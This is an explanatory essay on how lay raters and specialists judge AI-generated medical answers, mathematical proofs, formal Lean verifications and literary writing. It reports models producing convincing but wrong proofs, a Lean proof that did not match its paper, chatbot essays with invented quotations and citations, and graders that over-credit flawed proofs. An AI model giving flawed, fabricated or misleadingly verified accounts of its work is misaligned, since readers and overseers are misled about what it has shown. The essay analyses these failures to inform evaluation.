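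Patients and doctors can prefer the same kind of answer while looking for different things in it. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that patients often valued the extra detail in model answers. In some of the studies it covers, clinicians checked the answers for accuracy. In one of these, they rated a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, though a patient could reasonably find such answers clear, thorough and kind.

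A better comparison would have both groups rate the same answers on the same qualities. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* comes closer, with three physiotherapists and 224 users assessing the same two answers. The physiotherapists gave the AI's answer a median rating of "high" for clinical accuracy and the human's answer "middle". But the AI's answer was about 290 words long and the human's was 55, so a single pair can't separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. 37% of the users had a degree in a health-related field, so they represent lay raters poorly.

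### Whether the gap lies in noticing, weighing or taste

Pointing out an error to a lay rater and asking again can show why they disagreed with a specialist. For example, a rater who preferred the forum member's answer about blood clots could be told that blood thinners don't dissolve clots. If the rater switches to GPT-3's answer, they had probably missed the error. If they stay with the forum member because the question was about what the body does unaided, they weigh the error differently from the specialist. If they stay because they like hearing from someone with the condition, they want something else from an answer.

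Huang and colleagues did something similar with their specialists. After the specialists had judged the claims alone, an AI agent gave its own verdicts with evidence, and the specialists reconsidered wherever the two disagreed. They corrected their verdicts on 32 of the 40 test claims that they had got wrong and the agent had got right. They kept the right answer on 19 of the 23 where the agent was the one in error. After two more rounds with stronger agents, their accuracy had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the claims, but the specialists could evidently recognise many errors that they had not found themselves.

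Lay raters therefore seem to fall short of specialists mainly in noticing errors, and especially in knowing which claims to doubt. Specialists miss many errors too, and the evidence is indirect because Xu and colleagues compared reasons given for different answers. The two groups also weigh considerations differently, but specialists disagree so much among themselves that there is often no single specialist view to measure a lay rater against. Their tastes seem to differ less, because both groups want answers they can understand. Where tastes do differ, the lay rater isn't necessarily wrong, since a patient can judge better than a doctor whether the patient has understood.

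Pointing out errors would help a lay rater only if the rater could tell a sound correction from a bad one. The specialists who resisted the agent's mistakes had years of training. A lay rater could confirm the correction about blood thinners on a hospital's website, but would find it much harder to judge whether two clinical trials justify a general claim. Missing warnings are even harder to check, because the answer contains no sentence to look up. With a specialist's list of criteria, such as the dietitian's rule against certain diets, the rater would at least know what to look for.

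## Mathematical answers and proofs

The two physicists disagreed about how to explain a loudspeaker because they wanted different things from an explanation. Mathematicians have less room for that kind of disagreement about whether a statement is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that mathematical statements are either true or false, with almost no ambiguity. She adds that specialists can take years to review a long technical paper. Mathematics therefore includes some of the hardest answers for a lay rater to check and some of the easiest, such as the factors of 8,051 or the areas of two triangles.

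### Two coins and a wrong answer key

About 300,000 students took the SAT on 1 May 1982. In one problem, which Qiu and colleagues later used in their talk, students had to find how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), the options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. The answer key gave 3, but the correct answer, 4, was not an option, so students who had worked it out still had to pick a wrong one.

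Three high-school students in New York separately proved that a question on the SAT was faulty. The College Board, which sponsors the test, dropped the question and rescored the section, which changed some scores by up to 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. The error was the fourth found in the SAT in two years.

A rater can test the examiners' reasoning with two coins of the same size. The examiners divided the large circle's circumference by the small one's, and for equal coins this method gives one turn. The rater holds one coin still on a table, puts the other above it with the head upright, and rolls it around the edge without slipping. The head is upright at the bottom, halfway round, and again back at the top, so the coin has turned twice. With a jar lid three times as wide as the coin in place of the still coin, the head comes upright four times, at the right, the bottom, the left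 and the top.

Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* shows where the extra turn comes from by replacing the fixed circle with a square. Along each side, the coin rolls in a straight line and turns once for every length of its own circumference. At each corner, it has to pivot through 90 degrees before it lies against the next side. Four corners add 360 degrees, which is one full turn. The corners of any polygon without dents also add up to 360 degrees, and a polygon with very many short sides is practically a circle. If the fixed circle has radius *R* and the rolling one has radius *r*, the number of turns is therefore

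2π*R*/2π*r* + 1 = *R*/*r* + 1.

This gives 2 for equal coins and 4 for the SAT problem, in agreement with the earlier calculation from the path of the centre.

*Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983) examined how more than 100,000 students had answered the question and reported two small studies with a physical model. It concluded that the question could be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference, though almost nobody had noticed. Someone who walked around the lid with the coin, always facing the lid's centre, would see the coin turn only three times. A mark on the coin's edge that starts against the lid also touches it again three times. Two raters with the same coin and lid could therefore confirm different answers, one by counting how often the head on the coin turns and the other by counting how often the mark touches the lid.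 The College Board settled on 4, the number of turns seen by someone standing still.

### Answer keys that take hours to check

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and its answer keys are much harder to check than the SAT's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has one definite answer, often a whole number, and a program compares the model's answer with the key. Epoch AI designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

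Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate Epoch AI considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 147 of the original 350 (42%).

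The error rate was similar at every level of difficulty, but flawed problems were harder to fix in the most difficult tier. In Tier 4, the research-level set, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. In the easier tiers, it corrected 123 of 300 and removed 5.

The first reviews may have missed so much because checking an answer key thoroughly means solving the problem, and few reviewers can spend a day on each one. Differences in whether the reviews counted minor faults as errors might also explain part of the gap between 5% and 42%, but not most of it, because the May review found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Even one of the problems Epoch AI published as an example had a nonsensical formula in its statement, which the problem's writer acknowledged after an outside reader pointed it out.

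Lay raters can't correct FrontierMath's answer keys the way a viewer of *Jaws* can correct Benzon's "Cooper" by checking the credits. Specialists missed errors in the keys, and other specialists found them only after AI-assisted checking pointed them out.

### What Steiner's argument leaves out

A proof can't be checked against a single answer key, so the reader has to follow the argument. The argument may have a gap even if a lay reader can follow all of it.

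Most people would guess that a circle encloses more area than any other shape with the same perimeter. A four-metre loop of string encloses 1 square metre as a square and 4/π, or about 1.27, square metres as a circle. Such comparisons can't prove the claim, though, because there are infinitely many shapes. In 1838 the Swiss geometer Jakob Steiner gave an argument for the general claim that needs only school geometry.

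1. Take a figure with the largest area for its perimeter. It can't have a dent, because flipping the dent outwards would add area without changing the perimeter.
2. Choose two points on the boundary, *A* and *B*, that divide the perimeter into equal lengths. The straight line between them must also divide the area equally. If one side had more area, someone could replace the other side with its mirror image and get a larger figure with the same perimeter.
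3. Take one half and choose any other point *P* on its curved edge. The half now consists of the triangle *APB* and two pieces attached to the sides *AP* and *PB*. Imagine a hinge at *P*. Opening or closing it changes the triangle but leaves the attached pieces as they were. If *AP* is 3 and *PB* is 4, the triangle's area is ½ × 3 × 4 × the sine of the angle at *P*, which is about 5.2 at 60 degrees and reaches its maximum of 6 at 90 degrees. So if the angle at *P* is not a right angle, making it one enlarges this half. The enlarged half and its mirror image then form a larger figure with the original perimeter.
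4. In the largest figure, the angle at *P* must therefore be a right angle wherever *P* is on the edge. The points with this property form a semicircle with *AB* as its diameter. The other half has to be a semicircle too, so the figure is a circle.

A patient reader can confirm each improvement that Steiner describes. Together, these improvements prove that any figure other than a circle can be made larger without changing its perimeter. To conclude that the circle is the largest, Steiner also needed to prove that a largest figure exists, but he assumed it.

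A parody attributed to the mathematician Oskar Perron uses the same reasoning to prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Any whole number *n* greater than 1 has a square larger than *n*, so *n* is not the largest. The only number left is 1, so 1 must be the largest. Here too the improvement is sound, and the mistake is to assume that a largest number exists. A reader notices the mistake because the conclusion is absurd, but has no such warning with Steiner's argument because its conclusion is true.

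A geometry problem may have no best shape. Abram Besicovitch's work in the 1920s led to the discovery that there is no smallest flat region in which a needle can turn right around, because there is always another with less area.

Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet reportedly raised the objection with Steiner. Karl Weierstrass gave a complete proof by a different method in lectures in the 1870s. Later mathematicians also found ways to supply Steiner's missing step, one of which relies on a theorem Wilhelm Blaschke published in 1916.

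If a figure has perimeter *L*, no two of its points can be more than *L*/2 apart, so it fits inside a circle of radius *L*/2 and its area can't exceed that circle's. The possible areas therefore have a lowest upper limit, *M*. We can choose a sequence of figures without dents, all with perimeter *L*, whose areas approach *M*. By Blaschke's theorem, if the figures all stay within a bounded region, we can select some from the sequence that approach a limiting shape. Their areas and perimeters approach those of the limiting shape, so it has perimeter *L* and area *M*. A largest figure therefore exists, and Steiner's argument shows that it is a circle.

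A lay rater choosing between Steiner's argument alone and the version with Blaschke's theorem might well prefer Steiner's, which is shorter and easier to picture. No sentence in it looks doubtful. But a rater who has seen Perron's parody can understand the gap in Steiner's argument without knowing how to close it.

### How people and models mark proofs

The United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks students for full proofs, and examiners mark each of its six problems out of 7. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave the new problems to leading models, telling them to include every step and that human judges would mark the result (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Human graders with olympiad experience gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the available marks and every other model less than 5%.

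Petrov and colleagues then had two language models mark the same solutions. The prompt included the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of how to mark it. The models still gave credit for unjustified reasoning, and their marks were up to 20 times as high as the human ones. DeepSeek v3, however, had marked final answers in competition mathematics almost perfectly when given the key. Proofs are harder to mark by comparison because one can closely resemble the correct solution but omit an essential step, or look nothing like it and still be valid.

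Later graders try to make better use of the known solutions. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had models analyse reference solutions, draw up a marking scheme for each problem, and then mark in several stages. They tested this on 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which people had labelled each error, and on further solutions to the 2025 USAMO and International Mathematical Olympiad. The models' marks agreed more closely with the human marks, and they gave partial credit more consistently.

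In the most recent comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested a wide range of model graders against experts' marks on USAMO 2025 solutions. They describe expert checking as costly but still the main method. Their own grader chooses among the possible marks using a multi-armed bandit, a procedure for choosing among options when each trial gives only uncertain evidence about which is best. It beat an earlier system, ProofGrader, by 26.4% on quadratic weighted kappa and reduced the grading error by 14%.

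This version of kappa also penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. If an expert gives a proof 7 marks, the penalty is 1 for a grader who gives 6 and 49 for one who gives 0. A relative gain of 26.4% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.63 or from 0.75 to 0.95. A grader at 0.63 would still often be wrong about which proofs are correct, while one at 0.95 would come close to the experts.

These studies had no lay graders, who would probably have relied heavily on indirect checks. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says people who were bad at mathematics used to write it badly and emphasise the wrong things. The style of a proof therefore gave readers some evidence of whether it was correct. Tao thinks AI has made this evidence unreliable, because models' arguments "will always look convincing", right or wrong.

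Olympiad examiners have model solutions to work from. The First Proof exercise of February 2026 instead used ten research problems from specialists who had found proofs but not published them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. The company at first believed its attempt at the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. It had consulted experts of its own, so the mistake was not simply a layperson's.

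Mathematicians differed over how impressive the results were. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University told Scientific American that colleagues were in shock. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an open problem posed by Paul Erdős, was somewhat disappointed. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups entered a second round in June. Scientific American summarized the outcome in the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Most lay readers would have to take that grade on trust because they couldn't follow the proofs.

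### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* gives an example about factorials. The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The claim is that for every whole number *n* from 9 upwards, ((*n* + 2)! − (*n* + 1)!)/*n*! is the square of a whole number. When *n* is 9, the expression is 110 − 10, which is 100, or 10².

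1. A person or a model translates the claim into Lean. The translation says that for every whole number *n* of at least 9, there is a whole number *x* whose square equals the expression.
2. A person or a model writes the proof as a series of commands. In the example, OpenAI's model proposed *n* + 1 as the value of *x*, then called on standard routines for the algebra. Dividing by *n*! leaves (*n* + 2)(*n* + 1) − (*n* + 1), which is (*n* + 1)².
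3. Lean checks that every step follows from its axioms, the definitions and results already proved. If a step is missing or wrong, Lean rejects the proof.
4. A person compares the statement from the first step with the original claim.

Lean can't check that the translation matches the original statement, because it has only the translation. Suppose the translator had got one symbol wrong and declared *x* to be a real number, which can have any decimal expansion, instead of a whole number. The formal statement would mean only that the expression has a square root, as every positive number does. Lean would accept a proof of it, but that proof wouldn't show that the expression is a perfect square.

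A contradictory condition would be worse. If the translator also required *n* to be less than 5, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about such an *n*. An attentive lay reader might catch either mistake in a claim about squares, but a statement in research mathematics can depend on a long chain of definitions, each of which could differ from what specialists mean by the same word.

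Lean would have exposed the gap in Steiner's argument, because it would have required a proof that a largest figure exists. It would have verified the weaker theorem that if a figure has the largest area for its perimeter, then it is a circle. A reader who saw that Lean had verified "Steiner's theorem" would still have to notice that the theorem is conditional and does not establish that such a figure exists.

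Even people who work professionally with formal translations of mathematical problems can be unsure whether they are accurate. Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems posed by Erdős, of which 50 already had Lean translations, and directed an AI to write the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain, and it sought further expert review. It also uses Comparator, a checker built to withstand submissions that try to cheat. Comparator protects against faked proofs, but it can't detect when a valid proof answers a mistranslated question.

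Lean can still greatly reduce how much a person has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on long-standing open problems, with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a person checking the translation has to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. The accompanying file listed their review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent had made this comparison, which Lean can't check and people would otherwise have to make. Independent mathematicians privately read the proof of a result that OpenAI had announced in May and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

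The Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Someone who knew only that the result had passed Lean might have trusted the whole paper, although Lean had checked a different argument.

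### Verdicts on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families of related results, which may group a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, so the model can produce proofs far faster than specialists can review them.

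About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lee gives the number as 300, which is 42% of the 722 manuscripts, so the two figures agree if each manuscript counts as one main result. A patient lay rater could run Lean on these results to confirm that the formal statements have proofs, but a specialist would still have to judge whether the statements match the claims. For the other 420 or so manuscripts, a specialist has to check the whole argument. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors.

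OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one mistake had spread to several manuscripts. Papers that depend on the same argument are not independent of one another.

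OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

Lee calls that error elementary. Many people who took algebra at school could probably recognise a wrong sign if someone pointed to the line and explained the symbols. To find it unaided, they would have to follow a research-level argument as far as that line, which takes specialist training.

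Some of the claims are easier to refute than to confirm. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a manuscript's claim that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians use this function to study how prime numbers are distributed, and its zeros are the points where its value is 0. A single zero with a larger real part would disprove the claim, as a single sum of fifth powers disproved Euler's conjecture, but no search can confirm it because the function has infinitely many zeros.

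The specialists have mostly given first impressions so far. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with formal verification. Whether he meant one of the seven or one of the 30, the share is well below the overall rate of 42%, so a reader can't assume that the overall rate holds in every field. Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

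Others commented on the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Some of these manuscripts may still be correct, though, and Tao had warned that models make wrong proofs look convincing, so even specialists can learn little from the style about whether a proof is right.

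Lee also asked a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the manuscripts. Its reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and warned against citing it without a complete expert audit. Any lay rater could ask the same question, but would learn only that two models gave conflicting answers. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the results. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quotes a statement in which the group described the publication as the beginning, not the completion, of the work of human understanding.

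Later that month, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians are in much the same position as lay raters, because they can judge only the claim and its source.

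## Poems and fiction judged by lay and trained readers

Unlike an unpublished proof, a short poem is fully available to lay readers, who can read it in a minute or two. Trained and untrained readers still judge poems and stories differently, but it is less clear than in medicine or mathematics that the untrained readers are wrong.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

The best-known experiment on this is already dated because it used ChatGPT-3.5. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five short, not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath. They asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality.

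In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they judged imitations to be human-written more often than they did the real poems. In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the imitations higher than the real poems.

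Two further groups in the second experiment received information about the author that could be false. According to Nature Asia, people who believed that AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the qualities than people who believed that a human had, whoever the real author was. So readers partly judged the poems by their supposed source, and this indirect check worked against the preferences readers showed when they had only the text.

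Porter and Machery think the imitations did well because they were easier to understand. In explaining their guesses, participants wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They apparently expected to like human poetry better, so they attributed the poems they enjoyed to people and took difficult passages for a machine's mistakes. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. The more experienced readers did no better, although occasional reading is not the same as training.

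*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) showed that the imitations and the human poems were easy to separate. Davis's rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of each set. Five of its six mistakes on the human poems are Shakespeare's own sonnets. Anyone who can spot a rhyme can apply it, so participants' errors may have come more from unfamiliarity with ChatGPT's verse than from a lack of skill with poetry. Davis expects that people who first saw five examples of each kind would score very high, though he didn't test this.

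He also found that one supposed imitation of Chaucer consisted of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and that an imitation of Emily Dickinson began with a whole stanza of hers. A participant who called these poems human was therefore at least partly right.

Students of literature can also misjudge poems when they don't know who wrote them. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, some students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and one compared it to Keats, but the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Donne's reputation was then at its height, and Orwell thought that most of the students would have revered the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name on it.

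### Passages in the style of fifty authors

Porter and Machery had no trained readers to compare with their participants. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had trained and lay readers judge the same passages. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Nearly all had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree for writers. The 516 lay readers were recruited through Prolific and had college degrees but no special training in writing or literary analysis.

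The 28 writers also produced the human passages. Each chose authors from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received twenty excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage. They then wrote that passage as the author might have, in up to 450 words. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one passage by a writer and one by a model.

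Readers did not know who had written either passage. In one task they said which was better written. In another, they also saw the real author's passage and said which of the two was closer to it in style. Three trained readers and 19 lay readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author. They bought the books, cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each piece. They then trained each version to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the passages that the writers had imitated. Each version wrote one passage, and readers compared it with the three human attempts to imitate the same author.

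The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't. If readers choose the model's passage 70% of the time, its odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, and the human passage's odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio here is the first number divided by the second, about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passage.

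| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained, closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Lay, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Lay, closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The percentages show how often readers chose the model's passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues report them for the fine-tuned model, and the same arithmetic gives those for the prompted models from their odds ratios. The percentages are easier to interpret because odds ratios make a preference look larger than it is. The paper describes odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing, but the trained readers chose the human passages less than three times as often as the models'.

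A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, uses the same trained readers and a smaller lay group of 131. It reports that the trained readers preferred human writing to the prompted models' in 82.7% of cases. This figure counts each pair once, by majority vote, so it can be higher than the share of individual votes for human writing. If three readers each independently prefer the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority will prefer it in about 83% of pairs.

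Trained readers agreed with one another far more than lay readers did about which passage was better written. Their kappa was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for lay readers. At a kappa of 0.08, two lay readers would choose the same passage in roughly 55% of pairs, when chance alone would give about 51%. Lay readers clearly preferred the prompted models across thousands of choices, but this preference is a poor guide to what any one lay reader will choose.

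Lay readers agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.26, when they compared the fine-tuned model's passages with the real author's. They may have used the real passage as a guide to the right answer. But it had not helped them much with the prompted models. They split almost evenly on which passage was closer in style, while trained readers who saw the same original chose the human passage 71% of the time.

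The trained readers' reversal on quality is less certain than their reversal on style. The odds ratio of 1.87 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the model's passage between 52% and 63% of the time. The comparison used only 30 fine-tuned passages. The model won most of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count pools all the readers, and 21 of the 24 who judged each pair were lay.

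The human writers may also have written less well than usual because they had to imitate someone else and follow a summary. Chakrabarty and Dhillon answer that imitation is a traditional way of learning to write, and that the writers could choose whom to imitate. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot.

As independent support, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. But the readers had volunteered, the headline said that they were comparing people with AI, and the overall figure doesn't separate trained readers from the rest. They also cite a *New Yorker* article in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Neither source repeats the paper's comparison between trained and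 lay readers.

### What the trained readers had objected to

The human passages for the 30 authors stayed the same, so the trained readers changed their verdict because the models' prose had changed. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI-written, 3% of the fine-tuned model's, and none of the human ones. The readers may therefore have disliked the features that make prose detectable as AI-written.

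Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted model's passage if it had a high Pangram score. On style, a one-unit increase in the score cut their odds of choosing it by a factor of about six. Lay readers did not penalise passages that Pangram could detect. The trained readers had therefore noticed a real feature of the text, since a program could measure it too.

Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices. Three stylistic features together accounted for about 25%, leaving about three-quarters of the link unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was close to zero.

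The readers' written reasons suggest what else may have affected their judgments. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. If a passage moved them, they seldom said how. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the passage.

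The trained readers may have been objecting to clichés, which writing classes ordinarily treat as weak prose. Or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the passage down for its source, much as Porter and Machery's participants did when they believed that AI had written a poem. The prompted passages had both clichés and a chatbot's style, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It would help to know how the same readers judged a cliché-ridden passage by a person.

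The reversal fits the first explanation fairly well. The fine-tuned models were trained on the complete works of acclaimed authors, and the human passages were imitations by writers aged 25 to 35. A reader who consistently prefers accomplished prose could reject the prompted models' passages and accept the fine-tuned models' passages without changing standards. On this view, the trained readers were right about the prompted models, and would have been wrong only if they had concluded that no model could do better.

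Some of the 21 writers interviewed after learning that they had preferred AI passages were shocked, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They questioned their criteria and began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the text. Those are reasonable things to care about, but even trained readers can't identify them in an unsigned passage.

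### Readings that can be wrong

Other readers can test an interpretation because, unlike a preference, it makes a claim about the text. *KRISTEVA* (2025) is a benchmark for close reading, the practice of building an interpretation from details of wording and form. Its 1,331 multiple-choice questions are drawn from college-level exams. Its creators describe the right answers as relative, not absolute, but reject the idea that interpretations are arbitrary.

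A poem can support more than one reading and still rule others out. One Dickinson poem begins "Because I could not stop for Death – / He kindly stopped for me". A reader can defensibly take "kindly" at face value and see Death as a courteous gentleman, or hear irony because he gave the speaker no choice. But a reading in which the speaker goes out looking for Death is wrong, because in these lines he comes for her. A lay rater can check this by reading the poem.

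Other mistakes take training to notice. The poem's lines alternate between four stresses and three, as in many English hymns, and a critic might argue that the familiar rhythm makes the subject more unsettling. If a model called the poem free verse and based its interpretation on that, many lay raters would have no reason to object. They could look up the term, but they would first have to doubt the claim.

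Multiple-choice questions about a poem are also easier than a rater's usual task, because a rater who is given a model's essay on the same poem may have to judge an interpretation that nobody has proposed.

*Simulated Social Action* (Banting, 2025) examines academic essays written by chatbots. In June 2025, Banting, who teaches English at Mount Royal University in Canada, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude for original essays on *Anne of Green Gables*, L. M. Montgomery's 1908 novel about an orphan on Prince Edward Island. She then asked each model to revise its essay and explain how the argument differed from earlier scholarship.

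The essays read convincingly as literary criticism. They argued that readers should see some feature of the novel as "not merely" one thing but another, praised complexity, and politely corrected earlier critics. Copilot's essay coined "redemption by landscape" and Claude's coined "spatial becoming". In her earlier research, Banting had found several of these habits in published articles.

Much of the evidence in the essays was false. Copilot's essay quoted the phrases "the trees whispered" and "the hills watched" to show that Montgomery treats nature as a moral agent. Neither phrase is in the novel, where only people whisper and watch. Only one of the several quotations in ChatGPT's essay was accurate. Claude's essay devoted a paragraph to Anne's life in the spare room, but Anne sleeps in the east gable room because her guardian won't put a stray child in the spare room.

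A lay rater could find most of these errors. Banting says she is not a specialist in the novel, and she checked the whispering trees by searching an electronic copy, which takes seconds. The invented scholarship is a little harder to spot. ChatGPT's essay cited an article by Cecily Devereux in a real journal, with a volume and page numbers. Devereux has published on the novel, but not under that title, and the journal has other essays on those pages. A rater who looked up only her name would find a real expert and might accept the citation.

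Banting's training mattered more when she judged whether the arguments were new. "Redemption by landscape" and "spatial becoming" sounded to her like blends of theoretical terms that have become commonplace in criticism. She also recognised that ChatGPT's essay had borrowed its central idea, "counter-memory", from the philosopher Michel Foucault without naming him. A lay rater would probably count all three phrases as signs of originality. Banting did not trace the sources of the first two phrases, so her judgement of them depends on her experience.

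Her main objection would apply even to an essay without errors. She holds that criticism is a person's response to a particular book and to other critics, and that a model which predicts likely words does not respond to either. She expects that later models may make this less noticeable. But if a future essay quoted accurately and made a new and well-supported argument, a rater could not detect the failing from the essay, and might reasonably ask how much it mattered to a reader who wanted to understand the novel.

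One critic, writing in The Common Reader's *How good is AI at literary criticism?*, thinks models have also improved at this work. Until recently, the critic had thought them hopeless at criticism, though useful for explaining a difficult line or the rules of a card game in Jane Austen. A weaker version of Banting's complaint appears in research on student essays. Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, reviews five studies in which ChatGPT's essays were fluent and coherent but did less than students' essays to take a position and engage the reader.

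### Whether lay preference can be mistaken

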